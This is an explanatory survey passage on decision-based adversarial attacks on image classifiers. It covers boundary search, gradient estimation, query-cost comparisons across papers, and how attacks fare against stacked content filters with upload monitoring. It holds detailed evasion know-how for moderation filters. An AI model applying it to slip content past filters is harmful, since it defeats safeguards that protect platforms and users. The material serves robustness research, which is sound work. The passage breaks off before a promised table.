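# Decision-based attacks on image classifiers and their query cost against stacked filters

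## What does a decision-based attack see and try to do?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat", "bus", "accept" or "reject". A decision-based attack, often called a hard-label attack, is a method of finding a slightly changed version of a picture that receives a different label. The attacker sees only the classifier's final label for each picture submitted. One submission together with its answer is a query. Researchers study these attacks to find out how small a change can make a classifier err, and how many queries an outsider would need to find that change.

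### Images as points, classifiers as borders

A digital colour picture is a list of numbers. Many test classifiers accept pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, so the list has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries. Each entry is an intensity from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 150,528 numbers fix a point in a space of d = 150,528 dimensions. Every possible picture of that size is one point in this space, and most of the points look like television static.

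A classifier assigns a label to every possible image, even random static, and so divides the space of images into regions. The surface where the label changes is the decision boundary. If there are only two labels, the regions are an accept region and a reject region, and either may consist of several disconnected pieces. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2021) cites experimental evidence that the decision boundary of a deep neural network is rather smooth and only slightly curved, so it is nearly flat close to any one of its points. Many attack designs rely on this approximation.

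An adversarial example is a point close to the original picture but across the boundary. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of VGG-19, an object-recognition network, which may correctly label a photograph "tiger cat" and then switch to "bus" after a slight, well-chosen change to its pixels. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, point out that published evaluations start from a correctly labelled picture and assume that the changed picture still deserves the same label. That is reasonable for a faint change. After a heavy one, the picture may no longer show a cat and the new label would not be an error, so the definition of a successful attack has to include the size of the change.

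### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation size is the distance between the original and the changed picture, and most papers use one of two measures for it. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. If a picture has only four values and they change by 3, 0, −4 and 0, the ℓ2 distance is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the ℓ∞ distance is 4. If all four values change by 4 instead, the ℓ∞ distance stays at 4 while the ℓ2 distance rises to √64 = 8.

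At full size, the two measures differ much more, and neither models human sight. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, count how many queries various attacks need before the median change falls to an ℓ2 distance of 10 or an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Shifting all 150,528 values by 8/255 looks like a faint haze and gives an ℓ2 distance of about 12.2, slightly above the first threshold. Turning 33 black pixels white leaves 33 obvious specks, yet the ℓ2 distance is just under 10, while the ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible.

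Comparing figures from different papers also requires checking the units. Brendel and colleagues report squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of values in the image, so an ℓ2 distance of 10 becomes roughly 0.00066.

Let f be the classifier, x the original picture, y its label and ε the largest distance allowed. The attacker wants a picture x̂ such that f(x̂) ≠ y and the distance from x to x̂ is at most ε. Decision-based attacks often keep trying to shrink this distance until they exhaust the query budget, which is the largest number of queries the attack may make for one image. Maho and colleagues therefore define the success rate as the share of pictures for which the attack gets below a given distance within a given number of queries. Saying that an attack "needs 1,000 queries" is incomplete without the distance it reaches.

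### What the attacker can observe

Suppose a classifier internally gives a photograph a score of 0.62 for "tiger cat", well ahead of every other label, and a small change to the picture lowers this score to 0.61. What an attacker can learn from the change depends on their access to the classifier.

An attacker with full knowledge of the model, known as white-box access, can compute the gradient without experimenting on the target. The gradient gives how strongly, and in which direction, the score responds to each of the 150,528 values. An attacker who sees only scores still notices the drop from 0.62 to 0.61, knows that the change went the right way, and can estimate the gradient by repeated trials. An attacker who sees only decisions gets "tiger cat" both times. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the label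 typically changes only when the picture moves across or near the decision boundary, so the search has to stay close to the boundary.

The fourth route is transfer. The attacker trains or downloads a classifier to use as a surrogate, finds an adversarial example using full knowledge of that model, and submits it to the target, hoping the target makes the same mistake. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates transfer from score-based and decision-based attacks in its taxonomy, but the categories overlap in practice. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, published in 2026, divides hard-label attacks into those that use a surrogate and those that do not. An attack that uses a surrogate to choose its queries is still decision-based if the target returns only labels.

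Decision-only access, where the attacker sees labels but no scores, is the better model for attacks on filters. A service that screens uploads has no reason to report its confidence, and the person uploading usually finds out only whether the picture went through. Brendel and colleagues argued more broadly that real applications rarely expose scores. For commercial prediction services, however, Suya and colleagues consider it most probable that the attacker sees scores for the few most likely labels. This fits companies that sell labelling, which have a reason to report how confident each label is.

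With present methods, giving an attacker more information does not necessarily reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks, limited to 100,000 queries, against a target that returned its top label and its confidence in that label. Their own attack used the confidence and clearly beat the previous best for that setting, but SignFlip, a hard-label attack that ignores the confidence, outperformed it most of the time. An attacker can always ignore the confidence, so the result must reflect a gap in technique. Any measured query count likewise describes only the best attack built so far, and a better one may need fewer queries.

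### Targeted, untargeted, and accept-or-reject

An untargeted attack succeeds with any label other than the original one. A targeted attack has to produce one particular label, such as "bus", and is usually harder because the attacker must reach one region out of many. In both cases, Brendel and colleagues assume that the attacker already has one picture that succeeds, however different it looks from the original. Random static will often do for an untargeted attack, and any photograph of a bus for a targeted attack with that label.

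Targeted and untargeted attacks are the same when there are only two labels. If a filter has rejected a picture, the only other label is "accept", so the attack can start from any picture the filter accepts. Suya and colleagues mention face recognition that reports only a match or a mismatch. An accept-or-reject answer also conveys at most one bit of information, and less whenever the attacker could have guessed it, whereas one of 1,000 labels could in principle convey almost ten bits.

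The two-class case adds an asymmetry between the answers. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr call a query flagged if the target labels it as unwanted content and filters it out. This depends only on the classifier's answer, so a photograph of a puppy that the filter refuses by mistake is flagged, while a successful adversarial example is not, whatever it shows. Some filters internally distinguish several kinds of unwanted content. Changing a picture's label from one of these kinds to another does not get it accepted, and the attacker cannot see the change if the service reports only acceptance or refusal.

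### Where the idea came from

The same problem arose with digital watermarks before the term "decision-based attack" existed. A digital watermark is a faint pattern hidden in a picture, often to protect copyright, and a detector reports whether the pattern is present. Some detectors were publicly available, for instance in media players, so anyone could alter a picture slightly and test it again. Maho and colleagues trace research on this weakness to 1997. Linnartz and van Dijk's *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images* (1998) put the information leaked by such a detector at up to one bit per experiment.

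Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, later wrote identical formulas for the two problems, which are to find the smallest change that stops a detector from finding the watermark and the smallest change that makes a classifier return the wanted label. They say the two research communities had developed similar attacks and defences in parallel without noticing. Maho and colleagues go further and find all the ingredients of today's decision-based attacks in the watermarking papers. They describe HopSkipJump, a 2020 attack on classifiers, as very similar to a watermark attack published in 2006.

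The second line of work came from research on spam filters. Earlier studies had assumed that the adversary knows the filter perfectly, which Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought unrealistic. Their adversary starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit any other message to learn whether it passes. A cost function measures how undesirable each change to the spammer's ideal message is. Deleting the product's name, for example, has a higher cost than deleting some other word. The adversary looks for a message that passes at the lowest cost, or within a fixed factor of it, using a number of queries that grows at most polynomially with the number of features. Lowd and Meek stressed that the adversary needs only one such message and does not have to learn the filter's whole decision boundary. Replacing cost with perturbation size gives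 the modern problem, although the theorems that grew out of this work mostly cover linear and convex classifiers.

When Brendel and colleagues named decision-based attacks in 2017, they knew of no effective one against deep networks on natural photographs. They supplied the first, the Boundary Attack, which starts from a heavily changed picture and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. They tested it on 250 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the network ResNet-50, the median squared ℓ2 distance per value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for two strong attacks with full access to the gradient. The Boundary Attack therefore achieved changes about as small using only labels, but it needed more queries. Researchers have worked to reduce the number of queries ever since, and this work continues in papers such as *GuidedRay*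 (2026), on targeted hard-label attacks.

### From one classifier to a layered system

Nearly everything so far concerns a single classifier that answers directly. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) contrasts such a standalone model with the system around it. The paper studies leaks of private data, but two of the components it defines also matter here. A pre-processor modifies an input before the model receives it, and a query filter acts on the whole sequence of queries and may refuse some.

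Suppose a gardening website collects photographs of plants from its members. When a member uploads a picture of 1,200 by 900 pixels, the site shrinks it to 224 by 224 in the preprocessing stage. Three classifiers then examine the small picture. One checks that it shows a plant, one that it is a photograph and not a drawing, and one that it contains no advertising. The three classifiers form a filter stack because the site publishes the picture only if all of them accept it. The site also logs every upload, compares it with earlier ones and can suspend accounts with odd activity. The preprocessing, filter stack and upload monitoring together make up the layered system, from which the member sees only one answer.

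The member chooses 1,200 × 900 × 3 = 3,240,000 numbers, but the filters receive only 150,528, so many different uploads shrink to the same small picture. The stack accepts a picture only if all three filters accept it, so its boundary is made of pieces of their three boundaries. Monitoring makes a more basic difference, because the answer then also depends on the member's earlier uploads. The site may accept a photograph from a new member and refuse the identical file from someone who has sent 400 near-copies of it.

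*AESOP* (2026) states that most production systems built on machine learning, including content moderation, are still pipelines of several models. Experiments on related problems suggest that testing one part alone can make a system look either weaker or stronger against attack than it is. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) tested a classifier for particle accelerator sensor data with and without the preprocessing used in operation. Without normalisation or padding, the classifier looked 9 to 23 percentage points less robust than the real pipeline, because many supposed adversarial examples failed once they passed through that pipeline. In *AESOP*, where the attacker wants to waste the pipeline's computing time, the strongest attack on a single fixed model raised the workload 117-fold, while one that accounted for the routes between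 models raised it 2,407-fold. Neither experiment counted queries for a decision-based attack on images.

Suppose an attack needs 1,000 queries to find an image that gets past one of the gardening site's filters and is within a given distance of the original. Getting past the whole site might take about as many queries if one filter accounts for nearly all the refusals. It might also take several times as many, or the site might suspend the account long before the search is over. The number of queries needed against one filter therefore may not predict the number needed against the whole system.

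## How does an attack find a boundary and move along it?

Most decision-based attacks start with a picture that the classifier already labels as the attacker wants, and then bring it closer to the original. The hard part is reducing the distance without losing the label.

The closest successful picture lies on the decision boundary, since an attacker could move any other successful picture slightly closer to the original and it would still succeed. An attack therefore finds one boundary point and then looks for others nearby that are closer to the original. Debenedetti and colleagues divide this search into two operations. A check is a single query to find out whether one picture succeeds. A distance measurement is a series of queries to locate the boundary along a chosen direction from the original.

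### Finding the boundary by halving

The attack searches along a straight line from the original, at position 0, to the starting picture, at position 1. At position 0.5, every pixel value is the average of the two pictures' values. The original fails as an attack and the starting picture succeeds, so the label must change somewhere between them. Binary search finds the change by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half whose two ends give different results.

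Suppose the label changes at position 0.3. The picture at 0.5 succeeds, so the boundary lies between 0 and 0.5. The picture at 0.25 fails, which leaves 0.25 to 0.5. The pictures at 0.375 and 0.3125 both succeed, which leaves 0.25 to 0.3125. Every query halves the interval, so k queries leave an interval of length 2⁻ᵏ. Ten queries reach a tolerance of 1/1,000 because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and twenty reach about one in a million. The attack keeps the successful end of the final interval, so it always holds a picture with a wanted label.

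The line may cross the boundary more than once, and binary search finds only one crossing. If pictures succeed between positions 0.3 and 0.4, fail between 0.4 and 0.6, and succeed again from 0.6 onwards, the first test at 0.5 fails and the search moves to the far half. It ends at 0.6 and misses the closer crossing at 0.3. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, reduce this risk at the start of their attack by testing points at regular intervals outwards from the original until the label changes, before starting binary search. Their later measurements save queries by starting from the previous distance and widening the range by 1% at a time until it contains the boundary, but this can miss a crossing elsewhere.

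Binary search also needs the classifier to answer consistently when it is queried on the same picture. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) tested their attack on a classifier that takes a majority vote over random points around each picture. Close to the boundary, the vote could change between queries on the same picture, and the attack was unstable until they loosened the search tolerance to 0.01.

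### The Boundary Attack: a random walk

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues makes no exact distance measurements. It takes small random steps and keeps those that still succeed.

At each step, the attack draws a random number for every pixel value from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and scales the resulting change to a small fraction of the current picture's distance from the original. It then adjusts the new picture to be exactly as far from the original as the current one, so the picture moves sideways on a sphere centred on the original. If the new picture still succeeds, the attack moves it slightly towards the original and tests it again. If it succeeds again, it replaces the current picture. If it fails either test, the attack discards the step and draws another.

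Both step lengths adapt to the shape of the boundary. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of random sideways steps should land on the successful side. Brendel and colleagues shorten the sideways steps when far fewer than half succeed and lengthen them when the share is close to half or higher. They adjust the inward step according to its own success rate. Once the picture is as close to the original as it can get, almost every inward step fails, its length shrinks towards zero, and the attack has converged.

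The Boundary Attack assumes very little about the classifier, but it uses failed steps only to tune its step lengths, even though each failure shows that the step's direction leads out of the successful region. Chen and colleagues name these discarded steps as one source of the attack's inefficiency.

### OPT and Sign-OPT: searching for the best direction

Cheng and colleagues turned the attack into an ordinary minimisation problem, and their method became known as OPT. Let θ be a direction in image space and ‖θ‖ its length. For an untargeted attack on a picture x with label y, they define

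g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y.

g(θ) is the distance from the original to the nearest successful picture in direction θ. The attack looks for the direction with the smallest g(θ). A targeted attack uses the same definition, but a picture is successful only if the classifier f returns the wanted label.

Although the label gives the attacker no slope to follow, the distance g(θ) does, because a small change of direction usually changes it slightly. Suppose the boundary is a straight line 3 units from the original. A direction tilted 30° from the perpendicular reaches it after 3/cos 30° = 3.46 units, and a direction tilted 29° after 3.43. Reducing g(θ) step by step therefore turns the direction towards the perpendicular. The method also works on classifiers built from decision trees. Their scores change in jumps, so gradient-based attacks don't work on them, but g(θ)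 is usually still continuous.

To estimate the slope, OPT nudges θ in a random direction u and measures the distance again:

ĝ = [(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β] · u, with β = 0.005.

Cheng and colleagues average this over 20 random directions and move θ the opposite way, choosing the step size by trial. Each new value of g requires a full distance measurement, so one averaged estimate takes at least 20 binary searches.

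Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) showed in *Sign-OPT* that the attack needs only one query to find whether the distance went up or down, and that it can work without the size of the change. The attack has already measured g(θ), so it tests the picture at the same distance in the nudged direction. If the picture succeeds, the boundary is closer in the new direction and the sign is −1. If it fails, the boundary is farther away and the sign is +1. In the example, the attack would test the 29° direction at 3.46 units, and the picture would succeed because the boundary is at 3.43. In the 31° direction the boundary is at 3.50, so the picture at 3.46 would fail.

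Sign-OPT multiplies each random direction by its sign, averages the results and moves θ the opposite way. Each direction takes only one query, so the attack can use 200 directions for each estimate. Cheng and colleagues also tried a variant that searches for a single slope consistent with all the signs, and it performed about as well.

Both papers prove that their method converges, provided that the slope of g changes at a limited rate. For OPT, the number of iterations needed to reach a given flatness grows at most in proportion to the number of dimensions d. For Sign-OPT, the bound on the expected slope after T iterations with Q directions each is of the order

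√d/√T + d/√Q.

More iterations shrink only the first term. With d = 150,528 and Q = 200, the second term is above 10,000, ignoring constant factors, so the theorem gives almost no guarantee for full-size images. The evidence that Sign-OPT works on them comes from experiments.

### HopSkipJump: estimating the normal

HopSkipJump starts each iteration at a boundary point and estimates the normal there, which is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing into the successful region. Let xₜ be the boundary point in iteration t, and let φ(z) be +1 if picture z succeeds and −1 if it fails. The attack draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length 1, moves a small distance δ from xₜ in each, and averages the directions weighted by the answers:

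∇̃S(xₜ, δ) = (1/B) · Σ φ(xₜ + δu_b) u_b, summed over b = 1, …, B.

S is the margin by which a picture succeeds, computed from the classifier's internal scores. It is zero on the boundary, where its gradient ∇S points along the normal. The attacker never sees S and needs only the answers φ.

The formula works because the parts of the random directions along the normal add up, while the parts along the boundary point in all directions and largely cancel. If the boundary is flat, a probe succeeds exactly when its normal part points into the successful region, so multiplying by the answer makes every normal part point the same way. In 150,528 dimensions, the normal part of a random direction is typically only about 0.2% of its length, so the attack needs many probes before the sum stands out from the noise. It uses 100 probes in the first iteration and 100√t in iteration t.

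Binary search stops slightly inside the successful region, so more than half of the probes tend to succeed. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the average answer from each answer before weighting, and by dividing by B − 1 instead of B. If every probe succeeds, the answers contain no information about direction, so the corrected estimate is zero, whereas the uncorrected formula would return an average of random directions.

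Chen and colleagues prove how closely the estimate points along the normal on average:

cos ∠(E[∇̃S(xₜ, δ)], ∇S(xₜ)) ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S(xₜ)‖²).

E is the average over the random directions, and L limits how quickly the gradient of S can change from one point to the next. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The theorem covers only the error that would remain with unlimited queries from a point exactly on the boundary. Using a limited number of queries adds random error.

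This remaining error disappears as δ approaches zero. Chen and colleagues set δ = D/d, where D is the distance between the original and the picture from which the latest binary search began. The product δd in the theorem then equals D, so the error term becomes (9/8)(LD/‖∇S‖)², which does not depend separately on the number of dimensions. If LD/‖∇S‖ is 0.1, for example, the average estimate lies within 9° of the true normal. The guarantee improves as the attack gets closer to the original, as long as L and ‖∇S‖ stay about the same.

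The attack then moves from xₜ along the estimated normal by a step of

ξₜ = ‖xₜ − x‖ / √t,

halving the step until the new picture succeeds. A binary search between this picture and the original gives the next boundary point. For ℓ2 the tolerance is d^(−3/2), which takes 26 queries when d = 150,528. The ℓ∞ version uses only the sign of each entry in the estimated normal, and moves back towards the original by limiting how much any value may differ from it.

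The step-size rule comes from a theorem about an idealised attack that knows the true gradient and faces a two-label classifier. If its step sizes are ‖xₜ − x‖ · t^(−q) with q between 1/2 and 1, the line from the original to xₜ gradually lines up with the normal, and 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them is at most a constant times t^(q−1). HopSkipJump uses q = 1/2, just outside the range the theorem covers. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, this choice still beat steps of fixed length and steps that shrank in proportion to 1/t.

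### One iteration in two dimensions

Suppose a picture has only two values, a and b, with no limits on either. The original is at (0, 0), and the attack succeeds where 0.6a + 0.8b is greater than 3. The boundary is a straight line with normal (0.6, 0.8), and its closest point to the original is (1.8, 2.4), at a distance of 3. A binary search has brought HopSkipJump to the boundary point (5, 0), at a distance of 5 from the original, and the attack now probes four directions.

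| Direction u | Part along the normal | Answer φ | φ · u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | +1 | (1, 0) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | +1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.96 | −1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0, −1) | −0.80 | −1 | (0, 1) |

The attacker sees only the answers and computes the last column from them. The column's average is (0.3, 0.6), or (0.447, 0.894) when scaled to length 1. This direction is about 10° from the true normal. Two probes succeeded and two failed, so the average answer is zero and the correction would not change the direction.

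In the first iteration the step is 5/√1 = 5, which takes the picture to (7.24, 4.47). The attack succeeds at this point, but the point is 8.51 from the original, farther than before. The line back to the original crosses the boundary at (2.74, 1.69), which reduces the distance from 5 to 3.22. The smallest possible distance is 3. The iteration used four queries for the probes, one to check the step and ten for a binary search with a tolerance of 1/1000.

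Moving outwards helps because the attack then returns to the original from a better angle. If the boundary were straight, a longer step with this estimate would reduce the distance further, towards a limit of 3.05. On a curved boundary, however, the normal at (5, 0) is little help in predicting where the boundary lies far away, which is a reason to shorten the steps as the search becomes finer.

### RayS: searching over signs

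Under an ℓ∞ limit, attacks with full access to the gradient mostly end up changing each value in the image by the full amount allowed, either up or down. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) therefore searches only patterns that assign +1 or −1 to each value, and changes every value by the same amount r in the direction of its sign. An image with 150,528 values still has 2^150,528 possible patterns, but the attack no longer has to estimate a gradient.

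Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip*, give a simple reason to expect this restriction to help. On CIFAR-10, random patterns that changed every value by the full amount succeeded 43.0% of the time, compared with 18.2% for random changes anywhere within the limit. Their SignFlip attack, which did well in the comparison by Suya and colleagues, randomly flips a small share of the signs and keeps the flips if the attack still succeeds.

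RayS is more systematic. It starts with +1 everywhere and measures the smallest r that changes the label. It then flips the signs in one block of the picture and uses one query to check whether the new pattern changes the label at the best r so far. If it doesn't, RayS drops the flip. If it does, the new pattern is at least as good, and a binary search finds its smaller r. The first block is the whole picture, followed by halves, quarters and ever smaller pieces. Starting with large blocks makes sense because neighbouring pixels often need the same sign.

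In a picture with four values, for example, the pattern (+, +, +, +) might change the label at r = 20 intensity levels. The attack tests (−, −, −, −) at 20 levels, and the label doesn't change. It then flips only the first half of the original pattern and tests (−, −, +, +) at 20 levels. This changes the label, and a binary search finds that 14 levels are enough. From then on, the attack discards any new pattern that doesn't change the label at 14 levels.

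Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, the search ends at a pattern that no single sign flip can improve. A realistic search of a full-size picture stops long before that. Chen and Gu allowed 10,000 queries per picture, and even if every flip took only one query, the attack would run out of queries while its blocks still contained about 18 values each.

Debenedetti and colleagues recorded how several attacks divide their queries between the two operations when they attack a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet pictures.

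| Attack | Distance | Queries used for checks | Queries used for distance measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 100% | 0% |
| OPT | ℓ2 | 2% | 98% |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 77% | 23% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 93% | 7% |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 36% | 64% |

Sign-OPT differs from OPT mainly in how it estimates the slope, and that change moved three quarters of the queries from measurements to checks. RayS measures only after a successful check, but it still uses most of its queries on measurements because each measurement takes many queries.

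### Where the searches stall

#### Curved boundaries

When the boundary is curved, a local estimate of it is useful over a shorter distance. The Boundary Attack has to take smaller sideways steps, and HopSkipJump loses accuracy as L grows. Many designs rely on a nearly flat boundary, which is more typical of untargeted attacks. *CGBA* (2023) describes the boundary as gently curved for untargeted attacks and strongly curved for targeted ones, and presents an attack for each case.

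*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) measured curvature in targeted attacks by fitting circles to the boundary between successive points of the search. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average logarithm of the curvature was between 3.24 and 3.44, depending on the distance from the original. For three versions trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, it was between 0.17 and 2.36. Sun discarded values above 1,000 as unreliable, so the results are better for ranking classifiers than for giving their exact curvature. The resistant models were not quicker to attack, despite their flatter boundaries. Sun allowed them 60 iterations instead of 40 because the attack converged at a different speed.

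To handle curved boundaries, the CGBA attack searches along a semicircle from the current boundary point to the original, instead of returning along a straight line as HopSkipJump does. In the two-dimensional example, the semicircle from (5, 0) to (0, 0) passes through (1.8, 2.4), the boundary point closest to the original. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than (5, 0) is, so the search makes progress even if the boundary bends.

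Strong curvature can also make a single check give the wrong result. A line from the original image may enter the successful region and leave it again before it reaches the tested distance. The check then fails, and RayS drops a better direction. Sign-OPT records the wrong sign for the same reason.

#### Local minima

A boundary may bulge towards the original image in two places, one at a distance of 3 and the other at 4. An attack that starts near the farther bulge will probably end there, because every small step away from it increases the distance. The convergence theorems do not rule this out. Those for OPT and the idealised HopSkipJump guarantee only a point where the slope is zero, and the theorem for RayS guarantees only a pattern that no single flip improves.

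Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one picture, and it settled on two different solutions at similar distances. The starting point can affect the distance more. *BOSH* (2019) reports about 400 runs of Sign-OPT on one handwritten digit, each from a different random start. The final ℓ2 distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55, a difference of 14%. Chen and colleagues warn that targeted HopSkipJump may get stuck in a bad local minimum because it starts from an arbitrary picture with the target label. Running an attack from several starts reduces this risk but uses more of the query budget.

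Taking the largest available gain in each iteration can slow an attack down overall. Sun found that moving to the closest boundary point predicted by the fitted circles sometimes led the attack into a local minimum and slowed later progress, and that shorter moves worked better.

#### 8-bit pixels

The formulas treat pixel values as continuous, but ordinary image files store only whole intensity levels. On the scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255 ≈ 0.0039 apart, and rounding removes any change to a stored value that is smaller than half that gap.

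*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) examined how rounding pixel values affects published attacks of many kinds, most of which need scores or gradients. It found that 29 of 35 methods could in theory produce images that stop working once rounded, and that 14 of 20 tools lost some of their success in practice, in the worst cases falling from 100% to 10%. The Boundary Attack also adds fractional changes to pixel values. If a service accepts only ordinary image files, the problem would at least show up while a decision-based attack is running, because every answer already refers to a rounded image. The search may become harder, however, because small probes may no longer have any effect.

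HopSkipJump's recommended probes are so small that rounding removes them. At an ℓ2 distance of 10, the probe size is δ = 10/150,528 ≈ 0.000066. Spread over all the pixel values, this changes a typical value by about 0.00000017, or roughly 1/23,000 of one intensity level. If the current picture is a valid 8-bit file, every probe rounds back to that file, so all the answers are identical and the corrected estimate of the normal is zero. To change a typical value by half a level, a probe would have to be about 11,000 times longer. The error term in the accuracy theorem grows with δ², so the theorem guarantees nothing at that size, although the estimate may still be useful in practice.

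RayS can avoid the problem by changing every value by a whole number of levels. This leaves only 255 possible values of r, and a binary search among them takes at most eight queries.

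## How many queries do attacks on a single classifier need?

Published untargeted attacks now fool an undefended ImageNet network with a small change to the image after a few hundred queries under an ℓ∞ limit, or one or two thousand under an ℓ2 limit. Targeted attacks need several times as many. Against networks that classify small images and were trained to resist adversarial examples, the best targeted attack in one comparison failed on 94% of images after 5,000 queries. All of these numbers depend on how researchers count.

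### How papers report the cost

Some papers fix the query budget and report the median or mean distance that remains between the original and adversarial test images. Others fix the distance and report either the share of images on which the attack succeeds within the budget or the number of queries it needs. If the attack gets stuck on a few images, the mean distance can rise considerably while the median stays almost unchanged.

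Query counts can mislead when they cover only successful attempts. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) compared six attacks on ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. HopSkipJump and RayS averaged nearly the same number of queries, 1,220 and 1,244, but HopSkipJump succeeded on 12.7% of the pictures and RayS on 98.8%. HopSkipJump's average can be that low only because it leaves out the failures.

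An area under the curve combines results from many query budgets into one number. *GuidedRay* averages the success rate over all budgets up to 5,000 queries. Duwe, Münz and Hoos, in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (2026), add up the distances over the whole attack, weighted by queries. Combining budgets prevents authors from picking one that suits their attack, but it hides where one attack overtakes another. For example, Debenedetti and colleagues found that RayS is far quicker than HopSkipJump at first, but HopSkipJump finds smaller changes if the budget is large enough.

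### Why figures from different papers disagree

Image size alone can change the result. If every pixel value changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 distance is a third larger for a 299×299 image than for a 224×224 one. Some papers adjust for this by counting an attack as successful when the distance is below √(0.001·d), where d is the number of pixel values across all color channels. This threshold is 12.3 for the smaller size and 16.4 for the larger. Other papers report raw distances.

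Published results still differ widely when the attack, network design and norm are the same. Debenedetti and colleagues needed 3,591 queries to bring HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ distance on ResNet-50 down to 8/255, or 0.031, which means the attack had succeeded on about half of the pictures. Wang and colleagues allowed a larger change, 0.05, and almost three times as many queries, but recorded the 12.7% success rate above. For RayS, Debenedetti and colleagues report a median of 328 queries to reach 0.031, and Wang and colleagues report 721 to reach 0.05. Neither paper explains the gap, but Debenedetti and colleagues adjusted some of the default settings, and the trained weights may also have differed.

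Comparisons within one paper are safer, though they may favour the paper's own attack. Duwe and colleagues automatically tuned the settings of their attack, DACES, but ran the competing attacks with their original settings.

The ranking of attacks also depends on the network attacked. In the same experiments, CGBA had the best area under the curve on three of the seven ImageNet networks, including VGG-16 and the vision transformer ViT, and the worst on three others, including ResNet-101. (A transformer processes an image as a set of patches, while VGG and ResNet are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across it.) On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, HopSkipJump's area was less than a quarter of CGBA's on ResNet-50 but more than twice CGBA's on ViT. Duwe and colleagues ran only CGBA-H, the variant designed for targeted attacks, because the untargeted variant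 failed in most cases. CGBA's poor results may therefore be due more to that choice than to the method itself.

### The early attacks on one yardstick

Debenedetti and colleagues ran the main early attacks on the same ResNet-50, using 500 ImageNet images and no target label. Each attack ran until its median perturbation reached 10 in ℓ2 or 8/255 in ℓ∞.

| Attack | First published | Distance | Median total queries |
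|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2017 | ℓ2 | 4,555 |
| OPT | 2018 | ℓ2 | 9,731 |
| Sign-OPT | 2019 | ℓ2 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump | 2019 | ℓ2 | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJump | 2019 | ℓ∞ | 3,591 |
| RayS | 2020 | ℓ∞ | 328 |

OPT makes many distance measurements and needed twice as many queries as the random walk it was meant to improve on. Sign-OPT replaced most of those measurements with checks, which cut the number of queries by a factor of 3.4. Under the ℓ∞ limit, RayS needed one-eleventh as many queries as HopSkipJump because it searched only patterns of signs. In every case, at least half of the queries returned the label the attacker was trying to avoid, which matters if refusals carry a penalty.

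The Boundary Attack's 4,555 queries bring only half of the pictures within a distance of 10. Debenedetti and colleagues give a much higher figure for the original version, more than 100,000 queries, because theirs is the number needed to find small changes reliably.

### Searching fewer dimensions

Most of these attacks try random directions in the full image space, where almost every direction is nearly useless. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, calculated how useless. For a version of Sign-OPT with q random directions at right angles to one another, the average squared cosine between the estimated slope and the true one is

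[2(q − 1)/π + 1] / d.

With 200 directions and d = 150,528, the estimate typically has a cosine of 0.029 with the direction it is meant to approximate, so the two are nearly perpendicular.

A subspace attack draws its random patterns on a small grid, for instance 56 by 56 pixels, and enlarges them to full size. The enlarged patterns are smooth, and the attack searches only 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 dimensions. By the same formula, the typical cosine with the part of the slope that lies in this subspace is 0.117, four times higher than in the full space. The restriction therefore helps if that part has more than a quarter of the slope's full length. This usually seems to hold for natural images, since neighbouring pixels tend to need similar changes.

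QEBA, a 2020 attack, adds such a subspace to HopSkipJump. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* used 1,000 ImageNet pictures to compare both attacks with many later ones. The target was Inception-v4, a convolutional network that takes 299-by-299-pixel pictures. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distance left after a fixed number of queries. Later paragraphs explain the other entries.

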